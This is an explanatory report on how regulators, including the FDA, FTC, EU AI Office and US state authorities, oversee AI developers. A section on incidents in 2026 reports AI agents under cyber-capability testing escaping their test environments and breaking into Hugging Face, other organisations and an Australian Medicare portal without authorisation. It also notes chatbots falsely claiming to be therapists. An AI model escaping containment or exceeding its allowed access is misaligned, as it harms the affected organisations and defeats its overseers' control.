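# How regulators and government agencies oversee AI companies, and how far they constrain frontier development

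## What oversight of an AI developer can mean

Oversight of AI developers means that public bodies watch, test and sometimes restrict the companies that build artificial-intelligence models. These companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of others, several of them in China. They build general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software, and which other firms build into their own products. Medical regulators and some statutes call these foundation models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

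Product regulators usually start from a specific use, such as a drug that treats an illness or a car that drives on roads. A general-purpose model has no single use, so oversight falls to many bodies, most of which legislatures created for other purposes. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart (2026) call the American result "regulatory debt". They argue that the federal government keeps applying old laws to new technology instead of passing laws that fit. They make this case in support of a new expert agency, but their description of the patchwork holds whether or not one agrees with that remedy.

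Even the newer rules define the frontier differently. California's SB 53, a statute of September 2025, covers foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, so SB 53 also applies to companies that have only started a training run. A capability benchmark can't be used until there is a model to test.

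### Four stages

The developer first trains the model, running huge quantities of text, code and other data through it on specialised chips for weeks or months. This process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A regulator could ask for notice of large training runs, set rules for guarding the weights against theft, or in principle forbid a run. Most product law does not apply at this stage because there is no product or customer yet. Data-protection law is an exception, because training data contain personal information.

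The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model within the company, often well before the public hears of it. Much of the testing happens in the same period, and testers may switch off the safeguards that the commercial product will have, to find out what the underlying model can do. Few laws cover this stage. SB 53 covers it lightly, by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

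Release can mean an app for the public, an interface for other companies' software, or weights that anyone may download. Developers often release in steps, and Executive Order 14409 asks them to give the government 30 days with a new model before "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. Ordinary use follows release and is the stage regulators know best, with its complaints, investigations and recalls. The manner of release matters here because a company can change or switch off a model on its own computers within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

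### From a request to a ban

The weakest form of oversight is a voluntary request for information, which a company may refuse or answer selectively. A legal power to compel information removes that choice. In the European Union, such a power over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and by 1 September the European Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

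Testing lets a regulator examine the model itself, which documents cannot do. How much it achieves depends on the regulator's other powers, such as publishing results and setting standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The nearest American counterpart for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It tests models that developers agree to hand over. It has no standards to enforce, and in June administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

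A stronger regulator can attach conditions to a model, such as requiring the developer to sell it only to vetted customers, monitor its use or pay for an independent audit. A regulator with still more power can block a release or take a model off the market. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, a restriction it lifted within weeks.

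Fines usually rank as the most severe sanction, though that ranking is open to doubt. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection company Veeam, argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until someone can prove compliance might hurt more than a one-time penalty. That seems right for a developer racing its rivals, because it can budget for a fine but can't recover the months lost to a suspension.

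Drug regulation shows the full set of powers a regulator can have. In the United States, a drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency can halt the trial. The company then runs trials in growing numbers of patients and submits the results, and FDA reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company may not sell the drug until they approve it, a requirement known as pre-market approval. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval. The features that matter for the comparison with AI are that the maker bears the burden of proof and that the regulator's authority starts at the experimental stage, before there is anything to sell.

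No American body has comparable authority over frontier models in general. The review in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a developer may join or leave without breaking a law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework does not require licensing or preclearance. The service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

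### Five questions and fourteen lines

Bodies this different become comparable only if one asks the same things of each.

1. Is the power statutory or voluntary? A company can walk away from a voluntary arrangement, possibly at a political price.
2. At which stage does it apply: training, internal deployment, release, or use after release?
3. What does the regulator see? It may get only what the company publishes, or confidential reports, or the model itself.
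4. Can it stop a model, and if so, can it do so before release or only afterwards?
5. What has it done so far? Some powers have existed on paper for years without anyone using them against an AI developer.

The table gives a first answer to the opening pair of questions for the main bodies.

| Body | What it oversees | Basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration | Software offered for a medical purpose | Law | Before and after sale |
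| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business conduct | Law | Mainly after release |
| Italy's data-protection authority | Personal data | Law | Training; use after release |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI), United States | Tests of frontier models | Voluntary | Mainly before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of frontier models | Voluntary | Before and after release |
| US Commerce Department | Exports of sensitive technology | Law | Release and continued access |
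| White House, through its accord of September 2026 | Companies' policing of themselves | Voluntary | Company-wide |
| Authorities in California, New York and Illinois | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Law, not all yet in force | Internal deployment, release and after |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models | Law | Release and after; earlier tests in dispute |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | AI services for the Chinese public | Law | Before release |
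| US Securities and Exchange Commission | What companies tell investors | Law | Any, if investors are misled |
| US banking regulators | Banks' use of AI | Law | Use after release |
| US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Vehicles, including automated driving | Law | Use in vehicles |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Discrimination in hiring and at work | Law | Use by employers |

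Securities, banking, road-safety and employment regulators have only limited influence over AI developers. The Securities and Exchange Commission could pursue a developer that misled its shareholders about a model, and a banking supervisor could object to a bank's reliance on one. Neither has general authority over what a developer trains or when it releases the resulting model.

### The incidents of 2026

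Three disclosures in the summer and autumn of 2026 strained these arrangements. All involved agents, AI models that carry out a task in many steps with little or no human direction. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it believed it had sealed. Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had already told law enforcement when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, but it did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging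 Face systems, companies say*. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an OpenAI team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet, and that the company conceded in August that early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July; the two it had reached by then had noticed nothing. European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian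 Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Australian case came to light more slowly. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review and had documented it internally by 12 August. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the company wrote to Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety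 Institute heard of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September and complained about the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

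No public authority discovered any of these incidents. Hugging Face found the one in which it was the victim, and the developers found the others by reviewing their own records. Officials learned of the incidents from companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their own decisions to pause training afterward. The Australian government's systems had missed an intrusion into the government's own website.

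The authorities then used their existing powers. Fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition, branches of law far older than AI. He is seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation he can prove. No court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

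In the EU, the stage at which the breaches occurred made it unclear whether the AI Act applied. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubted that it covered the breaches, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, while a Commission official thought it could apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

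## The Food and Drug Administration and generative AI in medicine

The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and American law counts some software as a device. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. It does not review ChatGPT or Claude, although people ask both medical questions. Its authority depends on the purpose for which a company offers a product, so it does not cover a general-purpose model unless someone offers that model for medical use.

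### Intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. FDA officials look for this purpose, legally called the intended use, in labels, advertising and instructions, and the agency's regulations also allow them to consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. A bathroom scale sold as a consumer product for keeping fit becomes a device if the company sells it for detecting fluid build-up in patients with heart failure.

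The agency applies this reasoning to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content on request. Its position is that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions.

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of medical software out of it, among them certain clinical decision support software, which helps doctors and nurses choose a diagnosis or treatment (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the legal basis). Two law-firm commentaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), go through the conditions.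 To qualify, the software must meet all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or a monitoring system.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

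The exemption covers only advice to professionals. A company whose software advises patients directly has to keep it outside the definition of a device in some other way, usually by not offering it for a medical purpose.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most of those in the lowest class go on sale without a review. The rest have three main routes to market, and on each the maker must wait for the agency's decision before selling.

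The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. For example, a company whose program flags suspected lung nodules on a scan can cite an earlier program that does the same, and may not need a large clinical trial.

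A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request to ask the FDA to judge the device on its own evidence and create a new category for it. Later makers can use that device as their predicate. The highest-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval. The maker must supply scientific evidence, normally from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

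These routes suit products that stay the same after review, but software rarely does. A maker that changes a device significantly must ordinarily file a new submission. To avoid repeated filings, the FDA lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass and the limits the maker will observe. For example, a company might plan to retrain an image-reading program on new scans twice a year and promise to release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The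 FDA issued guidance on plans for AI devices in 2025.

### What the January 2026 guidance released

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, which explain how it interprets the law and where it intends to enforce it. The first covers decision-support software. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could previously offer a doctor only a list of options. The new version allows a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could name one antibiotic for a patient whose allergies rule out the alternatives.

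Such software is still a regulated product. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against it. The agency could reverse that choice without an act of Congress. It also left "clinically appropriate" undefined, according to Arnold & Porter, so the maker is the first to judge whether its own product qualifies.

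According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt. It becomes a regulated device if the maker adds unvalidated inputs or has it predict an imminent event.

The second document deals with general wellness products, which companies offer for healthy living rather than for managing a disease. The FDA indicated that it would not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose and blood pressure, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Companies can use generative AI to interpret these measurements. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, had already added a feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into personalised wellness advice. The company told MedTech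 Dive that the feature needed no submission to the FDA.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the looser approach to wearables and wellness software the same day. According to B1 TV's *OpenAI lansează o secțiune a ChatGPT pentru probleme medicale*, he described ChatGPT as a product to promote but warned of major safety concerns. But Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device.

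### One model in three products

Suppose a developer licenses one model that reads text and images, and three products run on it. A 60-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath describes his symptoms to a consumer chatbot at home. At the clinic, his doctor's software reads his notes and blood results and suggests possible diagnoses. At the hospital, another program drafts the radiologist's report from his chest X-ray.

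The FDA does not review a chatbot whose maker offers it for general use and tells users that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The decision support exemption does not apply here, since the user is a patient. If the company advertised the same chatbot as a way to find out whether chest pain is a heart attack, the chatbot would be a medical device.

The doctor's software clearly has a medical purpose, but it can escape review through the exemption because it works from text and test results, addresses a professional, and can list its reasons. The last condition is hard to apply to a language model, which will write a plausible rationale for nearly any answer. A doctor can check the guideline or blood result that the model cites, but not how the model weighed them. According to a commentary on Mondaq, FDA staff also worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer too much because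 it sounds authoritative. If the software predicted that this patient would have a heart attack within hours, it would probably need review.

The radiology program needs FDA authorisation because it analyses a medical image and so fails the first condition. A radiologist's signature on the final report does not change that. The maker would have to find a predicate device, file a De Novo request or seek premarket approval, and it would be responsible for the whole product, including model behaviour it did not design.

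The FDA most closely reviews the program whose every output a specialist checks, and does not review the chatbot that a worried man uses alone. This counterintuitive result arises because whether a product is legally a device depends first on its maker's purpose. The user's vulnerability is considered only after a product qualifies as a device.

### ChatGPT Health and its rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its guidance. Users can connect their medical records and data from services such as Apple Health, and the chatbot uses them in its answers. Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, which also lets subscribers connect health records. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

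OpenAI and Anthropic both disclaim a medical purpose. OpenAI says in its terms that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosing or treating illness, according to National Law Review's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, and Anthropic refers users to health professionals for personal guidance. The wording matters legally because the OpenAI product might have come under FDA regulation if it had been designed for diagnosis or treatment, as Nguyen (2026) observes in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*.

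Despite the disclaimer, the product reads a person's laboratory results and answers questions about them, which is close to what most people would call medical advice. In 2025, the FDA's advisory committee on digital health heard that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. In one survey, nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using them for that purpose. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

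Private lawsuits have addressed this conduct where the FDA has not. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. A court hears such a suit after the harm and decides it on one person's facts, whereas the FDA would examine a device before it was sold.

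### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not binding, and the FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not state what evidence the agency will expect from manufacturers. It also leaves open whether the ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers.

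Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that formal guidance is the goal, but it may take a while. Covington notes that for AI devices in general, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance documents followed years later.

The paper proposes to rate the risk of each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. Functions at the lowest level give information, such as a heart-risk score, without pointing to any action. Those at the next levels direct the user towards an action or act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the top act entirely alone. The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with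 chest pain ranks high. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The agency would consider an output's substance as well as its phrasing. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not make advice less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The agency would also consider how a long conversation can drift from general information into instructions. It would count excessive caution as a fault, because a program that sends everyone to hospital wastes resources and eventually loses its users' trust.

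The grid applies only to functions that already count as devices. If officials also used this reasoning to decide what counts as a device, it would be awkward for the makers of consumer chatbots. Covington's lawyers point out that the paper leaves that question open and does not explain how a position on the grid translates into the three existing risk classes.

Device makers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. With generative AI, the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for this. FDA staff therefore drew on how the medical profession assesses doctors, who sit examinations, practise under supervision and are reassessed later, but are never tested on every possible case. The equivalent for software would begin with benchmarking, a battery of tests outside the clinic. The paper lists ten areas to test, including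 whether the device recognises an emergency, expresses uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, gives consistent answers to reworded questions and stays within its role when a user tries to persuade it otherwise.

Clinical confirmation would follow, under real or realistic conditions. A maker might run the device on past patients' data, run it alongside doctors who would not see its outputs, or have actors play patients. For some devices, but not all, the FDA might want a prospective clinical study, in which researchers follow new patients. The scorer, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's underlying model.

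All of this would apply to "the final user-facing device" and not to "the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper, which Eglovitch (2026) quotes at greater length in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This limits the comparison with doctors, because a medical licence covers a person's general competence, while the FDA would judge one product for one stated use.

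Lawyers have also questioned whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Adrienne Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that a maker needs to specify what a device should do before anyone can set a pass mark, and that the paper does not explain how to write such a specification for a product whose outputs vary. That seems a serious gap, since a benchmark score means little until someone decides what score is good enough.

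The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics' commentary supports this approach. Its author argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted.

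The argument is sound, but monitoring detects failures only after patients have been exposed to them, so the argument is weakest for devices whose errors are severe or hard to notice. Lenz also doubts that the trade will happen. The FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to honour it, and some of the monitoring may require new legal powers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies' own updates.

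Many device makers will build on models they license from OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer. If the developer replaces the model after the FDA clears a device, the device may answer differently, even though its maker has changed nothing and may not know about the replacement. A change control plan is little help, because the maker can't describe in advance changes that another company will make.

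The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could let makers detect and respond to such updates. It suggests that a maker could rerun the original benchmarks after a change and compare the scores. The maker might also negotiate for advance notice or the right to stay on an older version.

A device maker may also know little about the model it has licensed. The paper suggests a voluntary master file, in which a developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and how the developer announces updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, compares this to drug review, in which a capsule manufacturer can show the agency a formula that it keeps from its customers. The file would not authorise the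 model for any medical use. FDA staff acknowledge that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and ask what would make a voluntary file useful.

### The comments, and the devices authorised so far

The comment period closed on 19 October. Patients, health-care providers and device companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their proposal would settle whether a hospital or its supplier is responsible, but would not by itself settle how responsibility is divided between that supplier and the developer of the underlying model.

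Stakeholders were similarly divided in earlier consultations. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after a committee meeting in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group, AdvaMed, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. A separate consultation on monitoring AI devices in use received more than 100 comments. Patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

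Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more than medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. None of the August paper's proposals would add that oversight.

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the same publication that none of the more than 1,500 authorised AI devices is generative. Commentary from the consultancy Innolitics suggests otherwise. It describes a product from the company UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, as having a language-model function that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics says the model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. The department may not count such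 a product as generative, which would reconcile the two statements, but neither party has explained the difference.

In March 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist. In June the company Aidoc announced the same designation for its own report drafter, First Read. MedTech Dive lists a third recipient, a Modella AI tool that analyses pathology images and clinical data. The designation helps a maker through development and review if its device might improve the treatment or diagnosis of a serious illness. It is not clearance or approval, and it does not allow any of the three products to be sold.

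Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA lets a few generative products reach patients without premarket authorisation while the companies collect data on how the products perform. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### How much of this reaches a frontier developer

The FDA's power is statutory and can be used before a product's first sale, which makes it stronger in these respects than almost anything else an AI developer faces in the United States. It applies directly to a developer only when the developer itself offers a product for a medical purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far avoided this with their consumer products by wording the stated purpose to exclude diagnosis and treatment. This does constrain what they may claim in advertisements, but it has not required them to submit a model for review.

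The FDA also affects model developers through their customers. A company that wants to sell a radiology tool will ask the developer of the underlying model for notice of updates, a stable version and records of what the model did. If the answers are poor, the FDA can refuse to authorise the tool, and the developer may lose a sale. Whether to cooperate is the developer's commercial decision. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere has little reason to keep a model unchanged for a single device maker, though one that wants hospital business might.

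The FDA has no authority over how a developer trains a general-purpose model, uses it internally, or releases it for general use. When a medical device uses such a model, officials see the finished device and whatever its maker knows about the model, which may be very little. They would consider a model's ability to attack computer systems only if it endangered a device. An FDA-style licence for AI models would need a different law, because the current one applies only once somebody states a medical purpose.

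The agency's influence on medicine is much greater. Levy Friedman describes most generative tools in health care as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies choosing administrative work that does not trigger device rules. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she told MedTech Dive. That caution is probably part of the reason no generative devices have been authorised, along with the difficulty of testing them. But the companies holding back are mostly device makers, and the models they would use keep improving for other customers.

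The FDA could try to extend its oversight under existing law. It could argue that a company intends a medical use, whatever its terms state, if it invites users to upload their medical records and knows that hundreds of millions of people ask its chatbot about their health. Courts might accept this argument, since intended use can be based on a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The agency would then have to review a product that accepts any question and changes whenever its developer updates the model, and its August paper shows that it is still looking for a way to do this. The agency's leaders have shown no sign of wanting to extend its oversight. In January they narrowed the range of software it regulates, and the FDA (2026) presented the August paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to bring medical products to market faster.

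## The Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices business conduct across most of the American economy. Unlike the FDA's authority over software, its powers do not depend on the purpose for which a company offers a product, so it can investigate a chatbot, a coding tool or a company's public account of its own safety tests. In October 2026 it demanded records of safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Reuters described the investigation as the first official US enforcement action over runaway AI agents.

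### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests, and the FTC can win a case by proving either one.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A company can also lose a case because it had no evidence for a factual claim, since customers assume such claims have a reasonable basis.

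Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the Act in 1994. It has three parts:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A company can act unfairly without saying anything untrue. If it keeps customers' card numbers on an unprotected server, the customers can't see the danger or do anything about it, and the money the company saves hardly makes up for the thefts.

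### From a demand for documents to a fine

FTC investigations usually begin in private. The agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to supply documents, written answers or sworn testimony before any lawsuit. The recipient can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

When the commissioners have reason to believe that a company broke the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. An administrative law judge inside the agency hears the case, and the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The FTC can also go straight to a federal court for an injunction, including a temporary one while the case continues. An injunction is the closest thing the FTC has to a power to stop a model, but a judge would have to agree to it, and the FTC has not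 so far sought one against a frontier model.

Most companies settle through a consent order, in which they accept rules for their future conduct, usually without admitting that they broke the law. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final. These orders commonly last 20 years, and those on data security often require an outside assessment every two years.

A first offence can cost a company very little. The FTC cannot fine a company for an ordinary first breach of Section 5. It can seek fines for a first offence only in special situations, such as when a company breaks the children's privacy rules or knowingly does something the commission has already condemned in a contested case. Until 2021 the agency often recovered consumers' money when it sought an injunction, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. It can still pursue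 refunds after a completed administrative case if it proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Breaking an order costs far more. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately, so one failure that lasted a year could cost $19.4 million. The total can be much higher if a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. For a company the size of OpenAI, the main consequence of losing a first case would therefore be two decades under an order, with fines for breaking it.

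The FTC has also made companies delete AI models, though only in narrow circumstances. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, agreed to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about how it used the photos, and reasoned that it should not keep the models it had built from them. Everalbum settled, so no judge had to rule on that argument. The argument does not fit the 2026 incidents well, because they concern what models did during tests, not how developers obtained the training data.

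### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relays Reuters reporting.

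On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to Curi's (2026) Axios report, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The request for marketing materials suggests that staff are considering a deception case, for which they would compare the companies' promises to customers with what their engineers knew. Records of safeguards would also help with that comparison. Curi's account does not indicate that the FTC asked to examine the models themselves.

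The demands for testimony followed on 26 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed sending them to Anthropic executives and to individuals it did not name at other AI companies. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors the same day, warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list every risk they can think of in documents for investors, so the warning is weak evidence of what the FTC will do, but it shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a design change possible.

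A senior FTC official told Reuters that the investigation also includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. In mid-October, Curi's source expected the FTC to send demands to outside organisations later. METR is a nonprofit, and Section 5 generally applies to businesses run for profit, so the FTC probably wants it as a witness. A civil investigative demand can compel anyone who holds relevant evidence to provide it.

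Infobae reported that by 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic and given no date for the testimony. The European Commission had also sent the two companies its own questions, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

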